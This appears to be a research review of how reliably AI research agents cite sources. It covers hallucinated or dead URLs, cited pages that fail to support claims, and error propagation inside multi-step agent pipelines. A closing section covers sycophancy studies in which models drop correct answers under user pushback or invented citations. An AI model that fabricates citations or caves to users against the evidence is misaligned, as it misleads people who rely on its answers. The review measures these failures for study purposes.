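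Results from a later study help to estimate how often the label is wrong. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, applied a similar check to chat histories donated by 613 people. For each citation, they recorded whether the address had appeared in the chatbot's search results. The check labelled 2.0% of the addresses that ChatGPT took from its search results as hallucinated, but only 1.0% of those it apparently supplied from memory. DeepSeek's records tie every citation to a search result, yet 1.7% of its addresses were still labelled hallucinated. A search engine normally lists pages it has visited, so most of the labelled addresses that came from search results were probably real pages that the archive had missed.

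The check labelled 3,190 of the ChatGPT search results that no longer existed as hallucinated and 2,566 as stale. If all of those pages were once real, the check mislabelled 55% of them.

Suppose the archive also lacked copies of about half the genuine dead pages in DRBench. For each address labelled stale, about one other real page would then have been wrongly labelled as hallucinated. This would account for 5.2 points of the 13.3% for Google's agent, leaving a hallucination rate of about 8%, and for the entire rate for OpenAI's agent and both Claude models. The correction is rough because everyday chats and hard research tasks lead to different kinds of pages, but it suggests that the evidence of invented addresses is fairly strong for Google's agent and weak for the three tools with the lowest rates.

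Other errors make the rates too low. Many websites return a 200 code for pages that don't exist and show the homepage or an advertisement instead, so an invented address on one of these websites would be counted as live. Of the dead Wikipedia links, 1,650 returned a 200 code, but only 305 of those led to a real working page.

Setting aside the 403 responses has a similar effect. To test that decision, Rao and colleagues opened a sample of uncertain ExpertQA addresses in a real browser and concluded that 99.7% of those with a 403 were not dead, but only 16% displayed any content. The rest showed a paywall or a screen that blocks bots, which proves only that the website is running. An invented address on a publisher's website could produce the same screen.

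The browser test also found live pages that the main check would have counted as dead. Nearly all the addresses that had returned a "too many requests" error worked, as did about a fifth of those that had failed to connect. Reddit, the most important case, made up 18% of GPT-5.1's addresses. It limits automated requests so strictly that the researchers opened some Reddit links individually and then decided to count them all as live. Counting them as dead would raise the model's non-resolving rate from 8.5% to 26.7%, but the spot checks make the lower figure much more believable.

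Reddit links may also have affected the DRBench results. Rao and colleagues dismiss the 456 Reddit links as too few to affect a total of 53,090, but most of them came from Google's agent, which had 11,309 addresses. If the check labelled all of these links hallucinated, they could account for up to four percentage points of the agent's 13.3% hallucination rate.

The published rates are best read as the share of addresses that failed to load and had no record in one archive. Because the rates contain errors in both directions, the true share of addresses that never existed could be higher or lower.

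### Giving models a link checker

Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, a small program that a model can call to check web addresses while it writes. According to its PyPI page, the program labels an address live if it returns a 200 status code. If the address returns a 404, the program searches the Wayback Machine, then labels the address dead if it finds a copy and likely hallucinated if it doesn't. It labels every other response unknown. This is more cautious than the main study, which treated timeouts and most other errors as failures.

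The researchers gave the three ExpertQA models the program for 435 of the questions and let them check and replace their links over several rounds.

| Model | Non-resolving before | Non-resolving after | Unknown after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

All three ended below 1%, but that figure excludes the unknown links. In the browser test, 11% of unknown addresses were dead. If the same share were dead after the repair, that would add another 1% to 2% of the links. The paper also reports a worse result for GPT-5.1, based on all the addresses the model proposed during the experiment. Of these, 0.6% were dead and 1.8% were likely hallucinated.

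The size of the improvement is uncertain too. GPT-5.1 had 46 addresses per question in the main study and 11 in this experiment. If the "before" rates include every page the search tools returned, part of the drop comes from counting only the pages the model cited. The repair very probably works, since a model that gets a 404 and acts on it will remove the link.

Not every model acts on the checker's results. In a preliminary run, the much smaller GPT-5 nano called the checker but then proposed the same flagged addresses again, in some cases for as many as 14 rounds. Its final answers still contained 48 hallucinated addresses, and 7.5% of its links were not live. Ordinary software could delete flagged links without relying on the model. Similarly, copying records directly from a database removed most errors in Szeider's experiment with academic references. Rao and colleagues suggest going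 further and preventing a model from citing any page it has not visited.

### What a working link does not prove

A model that has to replace a dead link may choose a live page that fits the claim less well. The repair experiment did not test for this, because it measured only whether the links worked.

A biomedical citation can lead to a real record and still not support the claim it is attached to. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked 4,863 citations from AI agents that had answered open research questions using medical databases. Only 0.7% failed to lead to a real record. Of the rest, an LLM judge rated 15.9% as not supporting the claim, and a judge from a different model family rated 10.6% that way. In one case, an agent reported that a Covid-19 vaccine was about 91% effective and named the right trial, but the citation number it gave belonged to a study of eye disease.

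Invented citations can go undetected despite the low failure rate. PubMed, the main index of medical papers, gives each paper a number and has assigned most of the numbers in its range. A number invented by a model will therefore usually match a real paper, and a link checker will accept it. An invented web address is easier to detect because it is more likely to produce an error.

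## Whether cited pages support the claims in deep research reports

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports, then automatically fetched the cited pages and tested whether each page supported the sentences that cited it. For the leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the claim. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) found higher support rates of 78% to 90% for four commercial agents. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in how the two studies match claims to citations.

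### From a report to pairs of claims and pages

Onweller and colleagues at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers gave every model web search and similar instructions, which set a citation format and a minimum amount of searching. They drew 130 queries from BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find things on the web, and from Du and colleagues' 100 research tasks, which Rao and colleagues also used in their study of dead links.

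A program that doesn't use a language model splits each report into sentences and finds the citations, whether they are links, footnotes or bracketed numbers. It pairs each sentence with each page the sentence cites. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program also applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. For example, if a passage reads, "The trial enrolled 120 teenagers. It lasted 12 weeks. Attacks fell by a third [4]," the program pairs each of the three sentences with the page cited as [4].

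Each pair then goes through three pass-or-fail checks. A pair fails the link check if the page doesn't load, either because it is missing or the site blocks access. In the relevance check, an LLM judge decides whether the page covers the same topic as the sentence. In the support check, a judge compares the sentence's facts, numbers and dates with the page. The pair passes if the page supports the sentence or is consistent with it, and fails if the page contradicts the sentence, lacks the facts or leaves the judge uncertain.

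This table gives the results for 11 of the 14 models. The first column is the share of queries for which the model produced a report with valid citations, and the other columns are shares of pairs.

| Model | Valid report | Link works | On topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
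| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Almost all the pages cited in GPT-5.4's reports are on the right topic, but by this test, about half of those pages do not support the sentence that cites them.

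Newer models did not reliably do better. Support fell from 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54.2% for Opus 4.6, and from 58.8% for GPT-5.2 to 47.7% for GPT-5.4, but it rose between the two versions of Claude Sonnet. Opus 4.6 also cited more off-topic pages. But if every page that supports a claim is on topic, 80% of Opus 4.5's on-topic pages supported the claim, compared with 65% of Opus 4.6's. The paper does not explain this gap. Differences in citing habits could account for some of it. When a model cites once per paragraph instead of after every sentence, the program assigns more uncited sentences to the cited page.

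Each model was probably tested on fewer than 130 queries. Success rates of 83.3% and 16.7% are impossible with 130 queries, but all 14 success rates match a whole number of queries out of 30. If each model received 30 queries, the leading models' scores are based on 25 to 30 reports each, and Llama 4 Maverick's on nine. Differences of a few points would then mean little, although the drop between the two Opus models is probably too large to be due to chance.

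### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search. They capped tool calls, the steps in which an agent uses a tool such as web search, at seven levels from 2 to 150. This table gives the share of pairs that passed the support check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
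| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Opus 4.6. The paper's headline drop of "approximately 42%" is the average of the two, so it is also in percentage points. The shares of working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92% throughout.

The downward trend is unlikely to be chance. Swapping one pair of neighbouring figures would put either column in perfect descending order, and a random order of seven figures comes that close only about once in 700 tries. The size of the drop is much less certain, because the paper does not report how many pairs were checked at each level and the percentages are consistent with small samples. GPT-5.4's starting figure of 78.6% could come from as few as 14 pairs (11 out of 14), in which case its 95% confidence interval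 would run from about 52% to 92%.

The paper attributes the decline to information overload. Under this explanation, a model can still pick relevant pages after a long search, but the more passages it has to combine, the more often it mixes up which fact came from which page. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately, because raising the cap changes the report as well as how much the model reads.

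An agent can learn very little from two tool calls, so it will probably make a few simple claims that stay close to the search results. With ten, it can write a longer report with more details and comparisons, which are harder to support. The smallest sample that fits GPT-5.4's results at ten calls is 98 pairs, of which 45 passed. If both guesses about sample size are right, the number of supported claims quadrupled even though the support rate fell.

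Writing more can lower the share of supported claims in other settings too. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), one agent made notably more claims when it reflected on its draft and revised it, but the number of supported claims did not grow in proportion. Longer reports don't explain GPT-5.4's last drop, however. Its results at 150 calls are consistent with 20 of 120 claims passing, which would be fewer supported claims than at ten calls.

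The scoring may also penalise reports that combine sources, because the support check compares a sentence with one page at a time. If a sentence gives a trial's size and its result, and cites one page for each, both checks may fail even though the two pages together support the sentence. An agent that reads more will probably write more such sentences, and users want a research report to combine sources. The citation check in *Dr.Credit* (2026) avoids the problem by also judging all of a claim's cited pages together, and it gives partial credit when they support only part of the claim.

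The type of search may matter as much as the amount. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) gave one model more and more search tools for writing reports on Chinese law. Adding a search of court cases to a search of statutes improved the report's evidence but made its citations less trustworthy. Adding web search then raised the average number of tool calls from about four to six, but the trust score hardly changed and the evidence score fell. The model made far fewer calls than in the other experiment, but the results show that an extra search does not always have the same effect.

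Researchers could test for information overload directly by giving a model the few pages it needs, along with varying numbers of other pages, and asking for the same number of claims each time. If the cited pages still supported fewer of the claims as other pages were added, neither longer reports nor more ambitious claims could explain the decline.

### How strict is the support check?

For the relevance check, the software keeps only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words of English. The paper doesn't mention a cut for the support check, but its pseudocode passes the same stored page text to both checks, so the cut could apply to both or only to the relevance check.

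If the judge sees only the first part of a long document, it can miss the evidence for a specific figure, which is often deep inside. Suppose 85% of citations support their claims, but for 30% of those the supporting passage comes after the cutoff. The judge would then find support for only about 60% of all citations. A cutoff would also lower the scores of models that read long reports carefully more than those of models that rely on opening paragraphs. It could explain some of the decline with search depth if agents that search longer cite more details from deep inside documents.

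Scores can be low even when the text of cited pages is not cut, though. For *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues used the full text, leaving out the roughly 15% of addresses they could not read, and still found citation accuracy of only 40% to 80% across public AI search engines and deep research agents. Their LLM judge's ratings correlated imperfectly with human ratings (0.62 on 100 items).

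The rule that applies one citation to earlier sentences probably causes more failures. It works for a paragraph that summarises a single page, like the example about the trial. But a writer may open with background, add an inference and then cite a source for the last fact only. The program would assign all three sentences to that source, and the first two would probably fail. Ignoring uncited sentences would be too lenient, because a model could raise its score by leaving its weakest claims uncited.

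Counting uncertain verdicts as failures is reasonable for a reader who wants to confirm a claim, because an inconclusive page does not confirm it. But the paper does not report how many failures were contradictions, missing facts or uncertain verdicts, so GPT-5.4's 52% failure rate does not show what share of its claims the cited pages contradict.

The judge's accuracy is also unclear. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand but do not report how often they agreed with it. Human reviewers make mistakes too. *DeepFact*, by Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, tested specialists with PhD-level training on claims whose correct answers the researchers already knew, and without assistance the specialists judged only 60.8% of them correctly. Reviewers of citations would probably do better, because comparing a claim with a page is easier than deciding whether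 a technical claim is true.

The check can also be too lenient. *DeepFact* points out that a page that supports the claim may itself be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

### Why an earlier benchmark gave higher scores

Du and colleagues used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract each statement that had a citation, along with the web address of the cited page. If several statements made the same point and cited the same page, the judge kept only one. It then checked whether the text of each page gave enough evidence for the statement. The researchers compared the judge with people on 100 pairs of statements and pages. It agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts.

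Their measure, citation accuracy, is an average over reports:

citation accuracy = average over tasks of (supported pairs ÷ all pairs in that task's report)

A report without any pairs scores zero. Each report counts equally, however many citations it has. If one report has two good citations out of two and another has 50 out of 100, citation accuracy is 75%, although only 51% of all the citations are good.

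This table gives the results for the four deep research agents and three of the 12 search-augmented models, all from spring 2025.

| System | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (agent) | 90.2% | 31 |
| Grok Deeper Search (agent) | 83.6% | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research (agent) | 81.4% | 111 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (agent) | 78.0% | 41 |
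| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 94.0% | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 39.4% | 8 |

The full range, 39% to 94%, is much wider than the range for the agents alone. Onweller and colleagues claim that models face a trade-off between citing more and citing accurately, and these results show a weak tendency in that direction. Dividing each system's supported citations by its accuracy gives a rough count of all its citations. Across the 16 systems, the rank correlation between that count and accuracy is about −0.35. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, with many citations and high accuracy.

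No system appears in both studies, so the gap between their results could partly reflect real differences between products. A commercial agent may have safeguards that a model in a simple research set-up lacks. It seems less likely that the models got so much worse in a year.

The way each study chooses its pairs is a better explanation. A judge that looks for statements with citations will tend to skip background and inferences, while the 2026 program assigns those sentences to the next citation. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured a single system, Nvidia's AI-Q, in two ways on the 50 English tasks from the same benchmark. Citation precision, which measures whether the report's citations are good, was 87.6%. Citation recall, the share of claims needing a citation that are adequately supported by one, was 64.5%. Scores for the same reports therefore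 differ by 23 points depending on whether the count starts from citations or from claims. Du and colleagues' measure is closer to precision, while the 2026 program's is closer to recall because it includes uncited sentences.

Pages that the software can't read add to the uncertainty. According to the notes published with the benchmark's code, *deep research bench*, its page reader may fail on some links or return different text from what the company's own system retrieved, and the citation scores are "for reference purposes only". But unreadable pages could not account for most of the gap. At least 94% of the links from leading models loaded in the 2026 study, so links that didn't load could explain at most about six percentage points of those models' failures.

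Two studies report very different results for Perplexity's agent. It had the best citation accuracy of the four agents in 2025, at 90.2%, but Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report that its listed sources failed to support 97.5% of its statements. They count all relevant statements, including uncited ones, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other. Perplexity may also have changed the product between the tests. Still, a gap this wide suggests that problems reading the report or its sources may have distorted one of the measurements.

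### Where in the agent's work the errors arise

Hirsch and colleagues traced citation errors inside AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which were the top three open-source systems on the benchmark's leaderboard. Each system divides the work among several components, most of which are language models with their own instructions. A searcher condenses the pages it finds, a researcher turns that material into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Facts and citations can get lost each time one component passes its work to the next.

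The researchers tested each component against the material it had received, not against the original web pages. An LLM judge first looked for passages in that material that supported the sentence, and counted the sentence as a hallucination if they did not fully support it. The judge then checked the supported sentences for three citation errors: relying on material that had no citation, dropping the citation altogether, and keeping only some of the necessary citations.

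On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the judge's labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. Kappa among the human annotators was 0.71.

This table gives the share of sampled outputs with a mistake, from 20 research tasks. For extracted snippets, a mistake means the snippet lost necessary context.

| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
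| Searcher, extracted snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher, summaries of one page | none | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher, summaries of several pages | 62.0% | none | none |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, which drafts chapters | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Components that handled one page at a time made few mistakes. AI-Q's search tool, which summarised up to three pages together, made mistakes in 62% of its sentences. This fits the idea that models confuse facts when they combine sources, and suggests that three pages can be enough to cause mistakes. However, the comparison is not controlled, because the components ran on different models. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit both summarised single pages, yet their mistake rates were 0.9% and 14.9%, a difference that Hirsch and colleagues attribute to the models.

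They then traced faulty sentences in the finished reports backwards to find where the errors came from. In AI-Q, they attributed 84.7% of the errors to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researcher, even though the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. One reason is that the orchestrator doesn't use everything in the researcher's notes. Another is that the tracing stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error counts only against the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the last step went wrong, and some of those claims may already have been faulty when they reached the orchestrator.

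About 70% of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q concerned citations, and nearly half of all its errors were missing citations. In one case, a researcher's note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders for the company's plan to keep its major holdings. The orchestrator paraphrased the note correctly but omitted the citation. A test that applies later citations to earlier sentences could match such a claim with the wrong page and mark it as unsupported, even though the agent had found the right source.

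Other errors started early, and no later step corrected them. In another AI-Q run, the search tool summarised pages about the United States Space Force's new office for the region around the Moon. It added a claim that was not in any of the pages, that the office would put tracking data into joint databases. The researcher repeated the claim with working links to real articles about the office that did not contain it, and the orchestrator accurately summarised the researcher's note. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, also found errors spreading from one step to the next when they audited six agents on tasks prone to hallucination.

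TrajectoryKit ran a small model, gpt-oss-20b, at every step, and 95% of the errors in its final reports were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached precise but invented statistics to sources that didn't contain them. Only 7.1% of its claims that needed a citation had adequate support, compared with 58.7% for AI-Q and 28.5% for MS-Agent on the same 20 tasks. Yet its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on the benchmark's separate measure of report quality, so a good score for writing and coverage is weak evidence that the citations are sound.

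MS-Agent scored low partly because its final reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes by code number, and readers cannot look those notes up.

Hirsch and colleagues tested two simple fixes to AI-Q on all 50 English tasks. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets from the cited pages instead of the researcher's notes. The other added a sentence telling it not to use information without a citation. Both raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70% without noticeably changing report quality. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the snippets and to 91.0% with the added sentence.

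The standard errors on recall are three to four points, so a gain of five points could be chance. The drop in missing citations, from 48% of the orchestrator's errors to 13%, is stronger evidence that the added sentence changed its behaviour. The researcher's share of errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%, as expected if the sentence fixed mistakes in the last step but not earlier ones.

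## What happens when the user pushes back

A user who doubts an answer can dispute it in the next message. If a research tool reports that a migraine drug works in teenagers, the user might ask "Are you sure?", insist that the drug failed, or quote a study. Such pushback gives the model a chance to repair a mistake, but it can also lead the model to drop a correct answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user when the evidence does not warrant it.

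Two studies from 2023 drew attention to the problem. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and linked it to training. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports that both the human raters and the models trained on their ratings favoured agreeable answers over correct ones. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues gave ten models seven classification tasks, then challenged their answers with questions such as "Are you sure?". On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, including wrong answers that they corrected. The share of correct answers lost ranges from 10% to 80% in studies of this kind, depending on the model and the wording, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026).

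### Claims that are easy or hard to check

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tried to explain why the rates vary so much. They asked 200 questions of eight models from eight developers, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In each conversation, the user first asked the question neutrally, then pushed a particular answer three times, more directly each time. If the question had a correct answer, the user pushed a wrong one.

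The researchers tested 13 kinds of pressure. In one, the user only repeated the claim. Eight others added a fallacy, such as an appeal to authority or popular opinion, and four added an emotion, such as despair. The study produced 103,939 graded replies, including those from a second run of two models with reasoning switched on. Two LLM judges labelled the replies, and the main results use only those on which the judges agreed. In a sample of 120 such replies, the majority label from three human annotators matched the judges' label 118 times.

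This table shows the share of conversations in which the model endorsed the answer the user pushed for in its last reply. It excludes conversations in which the model had already given that answer before the user applied any pressure.

| Type of question | What the user pushed | Endorsed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | A wrong answer | 1.3% |
| Shallow logic puzzles | A wrong answer | 6.4% |
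| Deep logic puzzles | A wrong answer | 29.7% |
| Quantities nobody can know | An exact figure | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | One side | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | The user's own choice | 77.0% |

Yang and colleagues explain the first three rows by verification cost, the amount of work it takes to check the user's claim. In a typical puzzle, a list of clues determines which person owns which pet. If the user claims that the Dane owns the dog and a clue says that the Swede does, that clue alone refutes the claim. If no single clue refutes it, the model has to combine several to find a contradiction. The researchers measured verification cost as the smallest number of clues needed to refute the claim, which they computed with a separate program.

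Every model gave in more often on the deep questions than on the shallow ones, by 7 to 43 percentage points. Differences between puzzles can't explain this, because each deep question was paired with a shallow one that used the same puzzle and clues. When refuting the claim took 12 or 16 clues, models endorsed it in 48% of conversations.

The kind of pressure made little difference. Across all the questions, models endorsed the answer the user was pushing in 15.0% of conversations when the user only repeated it, 12.9% when the user added a fallacy and 13.2% when the user added an emotion. Of the endorsements that lasted to the end, 84% began right after the first push, so a model that keeps its answer after the first push will usually keep it after later ones.

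These rates don't measure how often models gave up correct answers, because on the deep puzzles many models were wrong before the user said anything and then switched to another wrong answer. They also leave out cases where a model drops a correct answer for a different wrong one or stops giving an answer. The 77.0% for personal choices is not an error rate, because those questions have no correct answer. That rate varied widely by model, from 38.6% for Grok 4.3 to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash.

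The 1.3% for plain facts is far below the FlipFlop experiment's 46%, but the gap is weak evidence of progress because the newer study used common facts that the models knew well and counted only switches to one particular wrong answer.

### Flipping and deferring

Yang and colleagues call it *flipping* when a model adopts a wrong answer to a puzzle it can solve, and *deference* when it does so on a puzzle it can't. To tell the two apart, they looked at the answers the model gave to the same puzzle, before any pressure, in its 12 other conversations. They counted the puzzle as solvable for that model if it was right in at least 80% of those conversations, and as unsolvable if it was right in at most 20%.

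On deep puzzles, models flipped in 11 of 310 conversations (3.5%) and deferred in 114 of 321 (35.5%). Most of the failures therefore look more like ignorance than flattery, with the model following a user who sounds certain because it has no reliable answer of its own.

The split leaves out puzzles that a model solved only some of the time. The two groups together have a rate of about 20%, below the overall 29.7%, so the rate for the omitted puzzles must have been above 30%. Models are apparently also easy to sway when they can find the right answer but don't do so consistently.

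If models defer to users because they can't check the claim, more reasoning should make them defer less. Yang and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna at their maximum reasoning settings. The accuracy of Luna's first answers to the deep puzzles rose from 24.4% to 98.1%, and Sonnet's from 69.9% to 100%. Neither model then adopted an answer the user pushed in any conversation about a puzzle or a system of equations. Without reasoning, Luna had adopted the pushed answer on deep puzzles 12.5% of the time, and Sonnet 19.2%.

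Sonnet improved less than the 19.2-point drop in its rate suggests. Its reasoning ran past the length limit on 14 questions, mostly the largest puzzles and systems of equations, and the researchers left those replies out. In conversations they could observe at both settings, the rate fell by only 7.8 points. The researchers also tested maximum reasoning on only two models.

Reasoning works on puzzles because the clues contain everything the model needs. It cannot supply a trial result the model never learned, so for a research question the model needs to find and read the right source. On personal choices, reasoning barely changed Luna's endorsement rate (91.0% without it and 89.6% with it) but lowered Sonnet's from 44.2% to 25.2%.

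### Rebuttals that cite invented papers

Users often back up a correction with a source, and a model without search cannot look it up. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested how ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro responded to pushback on mathematical and medical questions. They used rebuttals of four strengths: plain disagreement, a claim of expertise, an invented justification and an invented citation.

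The models' answers changed between right and wrong in 58.19% of cases, and the paper counts all of these changes as sycophancy. In only 14.66% of cases did the answer go from right to wrong, while in the other 43.5% it went from wrong to right, which is what a user would want. Both percentages are out of all rebuttals, including those to answers that were already wrong, so the share of correct answers that became wrong was higher than 14.66%.

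Models changed right answers to wrong ones most often when the user's rebuttal included citations, although the difference was not significant for Gemini. They changed wrong answers to right ones most often when the user simply disagreed. Fanous and colleagues also found that once a model had switched to the user's position, it kept that position 78.5% of the time.

The citation may not have been what changed the models' answers. *FIGS* (2026) points out that each rebuttal repeated the weaker ones and added something, so the version with a citation also contained the disagreement, the claim of expertise and the justification. Gupta and colleagues also found that when the user objected after the model had answered, only the two strongest rebuttals named an alternative answer.

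To test how much naming an answer mattered, the researchers added one to the weaker rebuttals. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the share of replies that matched the user's answer rose by 49.5 percentage points for plain disagreement and 47.5 points for the claim of expertise. For the two rebuttals that already named an answer, the gap was only a few points. Much of a citation's apparent power could therefore come from telling the model what to answer. The results on logic puzzles and facts fit this explanation, because the user always named an answer in those tests and an appeal to authority added nothing. But that appeal didn't include an invented paper, so those results don't settle what a detailed citation would do.

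Timing could also matter. Fanous and colleagues reported more changes in mathematics when the objection came before the model had answered (61.75%) than when it came afterwards (56.52%). When Gupta and colleagues made both versions of the objection name an answer, the order reversed in three of their five tests. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a study of medical dialogues by Ping and colleagues in which a fabricated source raised sycophancy when it came with the question and lowered it when it came after the model had answered. A user who pastes a dubious abstract into the first message may therefore do more harm than one who brings it up later, but the evidence is mixed.

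Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used more elaborate fakes in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. For each question, a language model invented a paper's author, title, journal, year and two-sentence abstract. The fake paper supported a wrong answer if the model under test had answered correctly, and the correct answer if it had answered wrongly. The researchers tested three small open models on 500 school maths problems and 500 medical questions, using the same four kinds of rebuttal, but this time all four kinds named an answer.

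| Model | Maths, right to wrong | Maths, wrong to right | Medicine, right to wrong | Medicine, wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 25.2% | 48.9% | 80.2% | 85.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.6% | 37.8% | 81.6% | 80.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 24.6% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 84.5% |

These rates are shares of the rebuttals to answers that started out right or wrong, so they are not comparable with the 14.66% in *SycEval*. They also combine all four kinds of rebuttal, so they do not isolate the effect of the invented papers.

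In medicine, the models accepted false corrections almost as readily as true ones. They did better in maths, except for OLMo, which gave up correct answers more often than it accepted correct replacements. A plausible reason for the difference between subjects is that a model can redo a sum but cannot look up a treatment without search. Larger models may behave differently. The judge also had to compare free-form medical answers with a short reference text, which is harder than comparing two numbers.

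### What training contributes

Post-training usually begins with example answers and often continues with people's preferences between pairs of replies. Many researchers blame the preference stage for sycophancy, because people like agreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tests this with copies of the three models saved after each stage. On three sycophancy benchmarks, the copies saved after training on example answers already scored at least 92% as high as the copies saved after preference training. However, the example answers often come from larger models that had preference training themselves, so preferences may still have had an indirect effect.

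On the rebuttal test, the models were most sycophantic before any assistant training, when they gave up 59% to 78% of their correct answers. Their final versions gave up 43% to 68%. Yao and colleagues seem to find the opposite in their tests of 13 copies of small open models. The copies without assistant training mostly kept their answers when a user objected, and every assistant dropped its answers more often than they did.

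The wording of the objection probably explains the conflict. Yao and colleagues used an objection that named no answer, whereas the rebuttals in the other study always named one, and half of them came before the model had answered. Yao and colleagues also tested claims placed before the question, and even the models without assistant training followed them. Those models also gave more weight to a professor than to someone described as unreliable. Following a claim in the prompt and backing down in conversation therefore seem to be separate tendencies, with only the second depending on assistant training.

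When the user's objection named a different answer, most of the assistants abandoned confident answers as often as tentative ones. A model that sounds sure of its first answer is therefore not necessarily more likely to keep it.

### When challenging every answer raises accuracy

Many studies of sycophancy count only the answers a model changes from right to wrong when the user pushes back. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, also counted the answers changed from wrong to right. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and after each answer the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

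The effect on accuracy depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before the challenge, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and *k* the share of right answers that it drops. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

The first term is the gain from wrong answers the model corrects, and the second is the loss from correct answers it abandons. Setting the change to zero gives the break-even accuracy, *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*). Challenging every answer raises accuracy if the model starts below that point and lowers it if the model starts above.

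Suppose a tool corrects 40% of its wrong answers when challenged and drops 10% of its right ones. Its break-even accuracy is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 80%. This table shows what happens if a user challenges all of its answers to 1,000 questions.

| Right before | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers dropped | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 160 of 400 | 60 of 600 | 700 |
| 800 | 80 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 800 |
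| 900 | 40 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 850 |

The tool responds to the challenge in the same way in all three rows. At 90% accuracy, so few answers are wrong that losing 10% of the right ones outweighs the corrections. If the rates stayed the same, a second round of challenges would reduce the 850 correct answers to 825, and further rounds would bring the total ever closer to 800. In practice the rates probably change after the first challenge, since most models that abandon an answer do so then.

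A challenge is more likely to help when the user disputes only the answers whose sources look wrong, because those answers are less likely to be right.

Lee also tested two length limits for the model's reply to the challenge, 96 tokens (roughly 70 words) and 1,024 tokens. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and ARC contains school science questions. The break-even column is calculated from the published rates.

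| Model and test | Reply limit | Right before | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers dropped | Break-even | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | Short | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | 59% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | Long | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | 76% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC | Short | 85.9% | 21.3% | 3.6% | 86% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC | Long | 85.9% | 49.6% | 3.6% | 93% | +3.9 |
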